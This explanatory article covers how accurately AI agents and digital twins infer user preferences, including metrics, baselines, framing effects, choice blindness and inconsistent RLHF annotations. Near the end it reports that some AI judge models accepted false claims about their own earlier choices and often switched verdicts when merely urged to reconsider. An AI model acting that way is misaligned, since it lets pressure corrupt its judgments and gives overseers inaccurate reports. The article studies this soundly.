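# How accurately agents can learn a user's preferences from interviews and interaction

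## What it means for an agent to know what its user wants

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as searching, comparing options, filling in forms, sending messages and sometimes making payments. The person it acts for, usually the user, is its principal, a term from law and economics for anyone who hands a task to another. To act well, the agent needs a model of what the principal wants. The usual way to get one is elicitation, which means getting a person to express preferences in an interview, a survey, a choice task or an ordinary conversation. Psychologists, economists and market researchers elicited preferences long before language models existed. A newer approach is to give a language model the record of a person's responses and have it predict what that person would say or do next. How accurate these predictions are depends a good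 deal on what counts as correct and what the result is compared with.

### From the person to the prediction

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book a flight to a conference in Chicago. The agent asks a few questions, and Ana says she would like to keep the price down, does not mind an early start, and wants to arrive with some energy left. The agent then has to choose between a nonstop flight at 6:10 for $540 and a one-stop flight at 11:00 for $420.

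What Ana says may not match what she wants. She may sincerely believe that early starts do not bother her, yet have paid extra to avoid one on every trip. Or she may never have thought about early starts and form a preference only when the agent asks, which psychologists call a constructed preference. She will also leave things out. For example, she may need an aisle seat so she can stretch a bad knee, but not mention it because seats never came up.

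The agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from what Ana says. Her wish to arrive with energy left might mean she wants a nonstop flight, a later departure or a hotel room the night before, and she never said how many dollars an hour of sleep is worth to her. If nothing in the conversation indicates which seat she prefers, the agent will still pick one, based on what travellers in general want. It may well pick the right seat, but it did not learn that preference from Ana.

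The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent's estimate of a user's preferences as p̂ = p(D), a function of the data D it holds about that user. The first kind of error is a fault in D, which better questions can help fix. The second is a fault in p, which a better model can help fix, though no model can recover information that is missing from the transcript. A wrong booking alone is not enough to identify which fault caused it, so someone has to investigate. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su and Liu (2026) had an auditor check, for wrong predictions, whether the interview contained any evidence that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

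Some of D comes from observing the user rather than asking. Xu and colleagues separate explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the agent infers from behaviour such as habits or response times. Economists draw a similar line between stated preferences, which people express in hypothetical choices, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from real choices. Revealed preferences exist only for options that were on offer. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* gives this as a reason for asking patients about hypothetical services before anyone provides them. An agent that handles Ana's first long-haul trip has the same problem, because she has made no earlier long-haul choices it could learn from. Even a real choice is only indirect evidence of a preference. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences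 for Multicomponent Choice Options* treats both stated and revealed preferences as unobservable, and leaves open whether a revealed preference existed before the choice or formed with it.

Much of the evidence comes from two related kinds of system, digital twins and user simulators. A digital twin is a language model that uses one real person's data to answer new questions the way that person would (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026, *Synthetic Personalities*). Researchers can easily test a twin by comparing its answers with the person's on held-out questions, meaning questions whose answers the model has not received. A user simulator plays the user's side of a conversation so that developers can train or test an agent without recruiting people. It may imitate a specific person or just a plausible one. Neither system has to act on the user's behalf, for example by booking a flight, so good results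 with them carry over to agents only in part.

### Four things a model might match

One could check a model of Ana against her answer today to a question not included in the model's data, her answer to the same question two weeks from now, what she books with her own money, or how she feels about the trip once she is home.

Today's answer is the easiest of these to collect. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) scores its twins against a single round of answers, as do most of the studies that followed. But a single answer is partly due to chance. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why answers shift, including measurement error, people's uncertainty about their own view, and real change in the thing measured. For this reason, some studies ask the questions again later to measure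 test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer both times. This indicates how much of the first answer was predictable, but it does not show that the answer is true, because Ana can be wrong about herself and early mornings in the same way both times.

Ana's actual booking would settle that point, but this evidence is more expensive to collect because someone has to watch her spend money or set up a choice with real stakes. Her booking may still not be what she would want an agent to reproduce. Economists long treated choices as the measure of a person's welfare, assuming that preferences are complete, consistent and independent of irrelevant context. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, an article on "true preference" in behavioural economics, describes how that consensus broke down because people's choices systematically depart from these assumptions, and some of the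 departures have no plausible bearing on what is good for anyone. If Ana always books the cheapest connection and always regrets it, an agent that copies her choices perfectly will still serve her badly.

Satisfaction is closest to what a principal cares about, and in Xu and colleagues' definition, a personalised agent maximises it. It is also the hardest to measure. Ana may be content with a mediocre booking because she never finds out how the other flight would have gone. Most of the scores in this field are for answers, and a high score on answers doesn't establish whether an agent will book well or whether the user will regret the booking.

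### Measures of accuracy

For questions with a few fixed options, the simplest measure is exact match:

accuracy = predictions that equal the person's answer / all predictions

On a rating scale this is harsh, because a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 counts the same as a prediction of 1. Toubia and colleagues therefore score by distance, and Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use the same formula:

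accuracy = 1 − MAD / range

MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average gap between prediction and answer, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so predicting 6 when the answer is 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. On a yes/no question, the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, as exact-match scoring does.

The distance measure gives partial credit for near misses, so uninformed guesses can score well. If people's answers are spread evenly over the seven points, a program that always answers "4" is off by 12/7 of a point on average and scores 0.71. The same program scores 0.14 under exact match. Accuracies from studies that used different measures are therefore not comparable, even when both appear as percentages.

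Since people do not repeat themselves perfectly, researchers often divide by how well they do:

normalised accuracy = accuracy / the person's own test-retest consistency

Kinzinger and Hartmann explain that a normalised accuracy of 1.0 means that a model matches the person's answers as well as the person matched their own earlier answers. A model can score above 1.0. Suppose everyone has a settled leaning on a yes/no question and reports it on 90% of occasions, with slips occurring at random. Two answers from the same person then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that predicted every leaning correctly would match a given answer 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. This exceeds 1.0 because the model's predictions need not contain the slips found in the person's earlier answers.

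### The aisle seat

A larger problem with normalised accuracy is that an agent can score well without learning anything about individual users. Suppose that 60 of 100 users prefer an aisle seat and 40 a window, and that people repeat their own answer 80% of the time. An agent that always predicts "aisle" is right for 60 users, so its raw accuracy is 0.60 and its normalised accuracy is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Its maker could truthfully say that it predicts seat preferences 75% as accurately as the users do, even though it has not asked them anything. It is also wrong about all 40 users who prefer a window, the people for whom asking would have made a difference.

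The majority baseline predicts the most common answer for everyone. On a rating scale, the equivalent is to predict the average answer, which Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) call the item-mean baseline in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. If the majority baseline scores 0.60, an agent that interviews its users and also scores 0.60 is no more accurate than a simple tally of answers.

The no-information baseline is the same language model answering the same question with no facts about the person. Peng and colleagues call this an empty persona. It can differ from the majority baseline because the model has only general associations about travellers to rely on. If those favour windows, it will answer "window" a hundred times and score 0.40. A version given interview answers that scored 0.58 would look like a great improvement, but it would do slightly worse than the majority baseline.

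The demographics-only baseline gives the same model only facts such as age, sex, education and party. Suppose half of the 100 users are over fifty, and 40 of those 50 prefer the aisle, compared with 20 of the 50 younger users. An agent that gives the aisle to everyone over fifty and the window to everyone else is right for 70 users. Now suppose a long interview raises accuracy to 0.72. Dividing that by people's own consistency, 0.80, gives a normalised figure of 0.90, which sounds close to perfect. But the agent has closed 60% of the gap between the majority baseline of 0.60 and people's own consistency, and only 20% of the gap if we start from the demographics-only baseline of 0.70. With the interview, the agent is right for two more users in a hundred than it would be using age alone.

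One objection to the majority baseline is that it uses other people's answers to the question under test. An agent facing a new kind of decision would not have those answers, and Ahn and colleagues note that some researchers leave the baseline out for this reason. The objection is strong if the goal is to compare two methods on equal information, but much weaker if the claim is that the agent knows Ana in particular, because an agent that knows her should do better than a rule that ignores her.

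### Two correlations from the same data

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two series rise and fall together, whatever their levels. It looks like a way around the aisle-seat problem, and it is one only if the researcher computes it in the right direction. Here are invented ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much three travellers care about three things:

| | Arriving on time | Legroom | In-flight magazine |
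|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent's prediction for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The agent predicts the average for each question, so its predictions are the same for Ana, Ben and Cara. Correlating predictions with ratings across the questions for each person (along a row) gives 0.98 for Ana, 0.96 for Ben and 1.00 for Cara. The agent appears to understand each of them because everyone cares more about punctuality than about the magazine, and its predictions follow that order. The correlation across people for each question (down a column) is undefined because the predictions do not vary, and Peng and colleagues enter a zero in such cases. Distance accuracy over the nine ratings is still 0.89, so it does not reveal that the agent fails to distinguish between people either. Peng and colleagues report correlations across people for each question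 and point out that Park and colleagues computed theirs across questions for each person, so the two studies' figures measure different things.

Personality psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they compared people's self-descriptions with descriptions by friends. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) distinguish trait agreement, the correlation across people, from profile agreement, the correlation within one person. They credit the psychologist Lee Cronbach with the warning that a judge can do well on profiles through "stereotype accuracy", which means knowing what the average person is like.

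A correlation across people can also be high even when the prediction for each person is wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 miss each rating by one point, and so do predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The order may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which customers are more likely to buy. An agent with one user has to get the level right too, because it must decide whether that user would pay $40 for more legroom, which it can't learn from how she compares with other people.

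Ahn and colleagues make the idea of knowing a particular person more exact by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average for the question + the person's general tendency + the person's tendency on this question + noise

Ana rates legroom one point above the group average. Her ratings overall are a third of a point above the group's, so the remaining two thirds reflect either her particular view of legroom or chance. Separating the two requires a second round of answers, in which only a real preference would recur. To score a model only on how well it predicts people's differences from the average, Ahn and colleagues subtract each question's average human answer from both the predictions and the answers, then take the squared correlation of what remains.

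A model's individuation is how well it tells one person from another, beyond knowing what people in general say. A quick test is to shuffle the predictions for each question among the people. As Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, this leaves the group's averages and the spread of predictions unchanged. A model that has learned something about individuals will score worse after the shuffle, while the agent in the table will score the same because it predicts 6, 4 and 2 for everyone.

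## Preference reversals and framing effects

Every accuracy measure described so far compares a model's prediction with a person's answer, and assumes the person would have answered much the same way if asked differently. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the late 1960s. In some of their experiments, people choose one of two options but put a higher price on the other. In others, changing the wording reverses which option people prefer.

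### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. The two bets in a pair had nearly the same expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. One pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Amount won | Amount lost otherwise | Expected value |
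|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair of a safe bet and a long shot. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then asked more for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. A preference reversal occurs when someone ranks A above B under one way of asking and B above A under another.

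Indifference does not explain the reversals. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when their preferences reversed. Random errors do not explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which the probability of truly preferring the safe bet, p, is the same in both tasks and people sometimes misreport their preference. Under that model, the observed frequencies determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. Their three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits.

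In the third experiment, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel and heard their earlier answers before giving final ones. Eleven still reversed at least once. One student Lichtenstein interviewed had chosen the safer of two bets three times, but his final prices were 400 points for that bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, buy that back for 400, and gain 150 points. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this kind of trade. Two insisted that their original answers were how they really felt.

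The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from the way psychologists ran their experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, indifference, confusion and suspicion of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out. They paid some students according to their decisions and let them say they were indifferent. The reversals persisted and were somewhat more common among students playing for real money.

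### Two descriptions of one disease

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, published in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read these descriptions:

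- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, and a 2/3 probability that nobody will be.

Another group of 155 read these:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a 1/3 probability that nobody will die, and a 2/3 probability that 600 people will.

A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by arguing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but accept it when choosing between losses.

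The effect has replicated well, though it is usually smaller than in the original study. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. The standardised effect was 0.60, compared with 1.13 originally, and it was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk chose the certain option when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 41.0% when they were described as deaths. One objection is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. *Exactly*, a 2013 post by Joe and Leif on the blog Data Colada, tested more precise wording and still found the effect.

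Some experiments find little or no framing effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about COVID rules in their own state. Their answers differed between the two framings by only about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. His version said that one option would save "200 of those 600 people", which may have made it easier to see that the descriptions were equivalent. Most of the other pandemic replications he collected found effects at least as large as those of Klein and colleagues. The effect may also disappear when people read both how many will live and how many will die. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, describes an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which there was no framing effect when the certain option read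 "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die".

Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the gap between the groups also gives the minimum share of people whose choice depends on the wording. This minimum was about half in the original study, about a third on Mechanical Turk, and 22% in an older meta-analysis that Kühberger cites. Many of the others may have a preference that stays the same under either wording, but the experiment cannot identify them because nobody answered both versions. Similarly, an agent that has asked a user only once cannot tell whether the answer depends on the wording.

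### Why the answers change

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, but not far enough. A safe bet needs little adjustment, while a long shot needs a lot, so people overprice long shots. When choosing, they have no such starting point and can compare the two bets feature by feature. One student explained that he looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem". In *Compatibility effects in judgment and choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) hypothesize more generally that people give a feature more weight when it matches the form of their response, so they give extra weight to dollar amounts when answering in dollars.

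Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), found a related effect in choices that didn't involve gambles. They described two road-safety programmes, one costing $55 million with 500 expected casualties a year and the other costing $12 million with 570. When people chose between them, 67% picked the expensive programme. Other people saw the same programmes with one of the costs missing and filled in a figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who writes $30 million for the expensive programme implies that $55 million is too much, and so that they prefer the cheaper one. Only 4% of people gave figures that favoured the expensive programme. Choosing seems to push people towards the option that is better on the most important feature, while filling in a number makes them weigh the features against each other. Fischer and Hawkins (1993),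 in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, confirmed the difference and found that results from rating scales fall between the two.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec proposed a further mechanism in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They had students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students in the top fifth of numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The random number acted as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls later estimates towards it. Yet the students' prices made sense relative to each other, and nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis later found much weaker anchoring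 for ordinary goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), so the gap between $16 and $56 is not typical. But the experiment shows why consistent answers can mislead an agent. If the agent first mentions $100 for extra legroom, Ana may price every other upgrade sensibly in relation to that figure, and the agent could mistake its own suggestion for her budget.

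### Whether there is a preference to find

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a view on which people often construct their preferences from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Slovic asks, when equivalent ways of asking put options in different orders, "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist?" If preferences are constructed this way, there may be no true preference underneath the different answers, and no single question format has a special claim to be accurate.

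The political scientist Philip Converse had raised a more basic doubt in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which was that some people who answer a survey question have no view on the matter. He analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that on some issues many people's answers changed almost at random. On one question, about whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the pattern fitted a population with two groups, one holding firm opinions and the other answering at random. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes. They contain no information about what a person wants, unlike the answers of someone who constructs a preference by weighing real considerations. The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions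 can produce the same instability in people who do have opinions.

Plott became the best-known defender of the view that people discover their preferences. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he argued that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first, and that practice, feedback and real stakes bring their choices into line with preferences they had all along. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment by Cox and Grether (1996), reported in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reversals largely disappeared after people had priced the same bets in several rounds of an auction. Kühberger also cites research in which describing a product in positive or negative terms had less effect, or none, once people had tried it. However, the psychologists who first reported reversals also found them in 1973 among experienced gamblers playing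 for real money in a Las Vegas casino. General familiarity with gambling evidently did not help as much as repeated feedback on the same decision. This suggests that an agent will find firmer preferences about things a user does often, such as commuting or ordering groceries, than about a first house or a once-in-a-lifetime trip.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher known for his own experiments on constructed preferences, later argued that such experiments reveal only part of what people want. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he describes inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions that may stay hidden until someone experiences the thing itself. A shopper might choose a medium pillow just because it sits between a soft one and a firm one, but how well she sleeps on it has little to do with the other options. Experiments that ask people to choose between closely matched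 options will therefore tend to show context effects, and may miss strong likes and dislikes that no wording would change. If Simonson is right, users have lasting preferences that an agent could learn, but an interview may not reveal them.

*Determinants of Customers' Responses to Customized Offers* (Simonson, 2005) is about companies that were starting to measure customers' preferences and tailor offers to them, much as a personal agent would. Simonson argued that success depends on how stable a customer's preferences are and how well the customer knows them. People who have firm preferences and know them well can judge whether an offer fits, and may not need much help. When preferences are unstable, the customer's reaction depends more on how attractive the offer looks at the time. People who realise that their preferences are unclear may also welcome advice. If a customer with unstable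 preferences is pleased with a tailored offer, that therefore doesn't show that the company measured those preferences correctly.

### Unstable answers in AI training data

Developers of language models rely heavily on people's stated judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rate or compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether the judgments are preferences at all. They sort annotators' responses into four types, illustrated here with ratings that individual annotators gave to the same exchange on different occasions:

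| Type of response | Where it comes from | Example (ratings out of 100) | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
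| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or the scale | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. Repeating a question later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. The third test changes the order of the options, and the fourth compares answers to different questions about the same value. No consistency test can detect an annotator who reliably takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive". Similarly, Ana might say every time that she wants a comfortable flight and mean a quiet one.

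Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. They counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the items were very similar but the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same exchange. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions describe only inconsistent pairs, so they do not mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about.

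For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent. In 71% of cases an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms. Inattention may explain some of this, but the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators.

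The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's choice of whose answers to keep would therefore change what a model learns to refuse. The new verdicts may not be better, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict annotators rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the trained model.

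Unstable answers can still be useful if they reflect a weak preference. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a model can learn that preference and its strength, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept for constructed preferences. Suppose Ana chooses aisle seats 75% of the time, with the rest due to chance. An agent that always picks the aisle will match her 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and no agent could do better without knowing what makes her switch. But suppose instead that Ana picks whichever seat is listed first. If the aisle came first 75% of the time, she would appear to have the same preference for it, when in fact she has no preference between the seats. An agent that treats every answer as a noisy report of a fixed preference would then become more and more confident about an effect of its own list.

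### Asking in two formats

An agent can check for this kind of instability by asking about an important preference in two ways. Suppose Ana picks the nonstop flight, which costs $120 more than the one-stop. Her choice implies that the nonstop is worth at least that much more to her. Later, the agent asks for the most she would add to the price of the one-stop to get the nonstop, and she says $60. The agent would book the nonstop if it had only her choice and the one-stop if it had only her price, but with both it knows that her preference is not settled at this price. If the difference in fares were $40, both answers would favour the nonstop and the agent could book it. At $100 they conflict, so it should show her both flights and let her decide.

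The agent should expect some disagreement in this direction, because questions about money draw attention to money. The size of the gap is more informative when the agent can compare it with Ana's gaps on other questions or with other users' gaps. Repeating one of the questions in the same format would also help show how much of the gap is noise.

Agreement between Ana's two answers can be misleading too. If the questions come close together, she may remember her first answer and stick to it. The first question might also create the preference she reports in the second. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe elicitation as "itself an intervention in preference formation", and cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Experiments on choice blindness have found that people can defend an answer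 they never gave, so asking Ana for her reasons is no substitute for asking the question again. The agent can reduce its influence by leaving some time between the questions, describing gains and losses together, and letting her name a price before it mentions one. Answering two questions about every seat and meal would be tedious, so the second is best kept for bookings that are expensive or hard to cancel.

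## Choice blindness and failures of self-prediction

An agent will often also ask a user why she made an earlier choice and what she would do or enjoy in future. If Ana can explain why she paid extra for a nonstop flight last year, the agent will know what to look for when no nonstop is available. It can also judge whether a night train would suit her before she has tried one, if she can predict how she would feel about it. Psychologists have compared both kinds of answer with what people did and felt, and found systematic errors in each.

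### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one demonstration, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to look along a whole row before deciding. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

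Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving students a woman's application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The students rated the woman and then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Nisbett and Bellows measured the actual influence by comparing the ratings of students who had read different versions. The students' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects for ratings of her intelligence. The correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she was and 0.11 for how flexible they thought she was.

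People who had not read any application guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment. Their guesses closely resembled the students' reports and were about as accurate. Such guesses provide a baseline for evaluating explanations, as the majority baseline does for predictions. Ana's account of why she chose a flight shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a stranger's guess.

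The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because each compares averages for only five details. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the experiment in 1978 and concluded that participants did have some access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might report correctly that one pair felt smoother to her, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a great deal about their own sensations, feelings and plans. An agent can therefore trust Ana more when she says she hated a flight than when she says why.

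*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found a similar mismatch between users' stated reasons and their preferences. Users named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. An assistant that relied on this explanation would have offered help with the wrong emails. The researchers suggest that users named urgency because urgent emails are stressful and so come to mind easily, and because urgency sounds like a respectable reason for needing help.

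### Swapping the photographs

The stocking experiment shows that the shoppers' explanations, taken as a group, left something out, but not that any one shopper's explanation was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show that an individual's explanation could be false. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it.

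Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of faces and chose one from each pair. In three rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and slid over the face the participant had rejected instead of the chosen one. The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they identified in an interview afterwards. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. Participants who had unlimited time to choose noticed slightly more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

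Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped photographs equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some reasons for swapped photographs applied only to the face the participant had rejected. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others applied only to the original choice, such as a smile that was missing from the photograph in the participant's hand. So an interviewer cannot recognise an invented reason by how sincere or specific it sounds. Even among participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

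People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they picked, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now saw the same rating beside a statement that it should be permitted.

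The experimenter had participants read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and checked each answer by asking "so you do agree that…?" or the opposite. Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants with stronger opinions on a statement corrected it more often, but they still left nearly a third of the reversals uncorrected when their original rating was at the end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

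Agents often summarize what a user has told them and ask for confirmation, which is close to what the experimenter did here. If an agent has wrongly recorded that Ana likes early flights and asks, "So you'd rather start early?", she may say yes and add that it leaves her afternoon free. The agent would then have a confirmed preference, and a reason for it, that came from its own mistake.

### Swapping chatbot responses

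In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the photograph experiment to the kind of judgments that developers use in RLHF. Fifty crowdworkers each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify choosing it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs.

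In one case the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker chose a response about the planet Venus and then saw a different one, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The worker justified this second response by praising its "specific and accurate information". But most justifications did not fit the swapped response so closely:

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share of 200 |
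|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either one in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

More justifications matched the worker's real choice than the false one. Wu thinks this suggests that people remembered something of their choice without recognising the swap. A questionnaire afterwards also showed more awareness than the objections did, and nine workers who had never objected could describe the manipulation. Wu used language models to sort the justifications, and notes that having people check some of the sorting would increase confidence in the result.

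The 91% measures how often people let a false record of their choice stand when they can no longer see the alternative. It is not an error rate for preference data, because annotation platforms do not normally swap people's choices. The result matters most for developers who ask annotators to justify their ratings as a quality check. A developer reading these justifications would have learned of 18 swaps from objections, and could have caught some others only by comparing the reasons closely with both responses.

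Wu also tested fifteen AI models as judges by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some models relied on their own written reasoning to catch the mistake. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its first choice without reasons, it accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter described the judges' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

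In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score responses, on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels was enough to halve the average difference in score between better and worse responses. The usual accuracy measure barely changed when few labels were reversed, falling by only 0.9 percentage points at 10%.

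### Noticing without saying so

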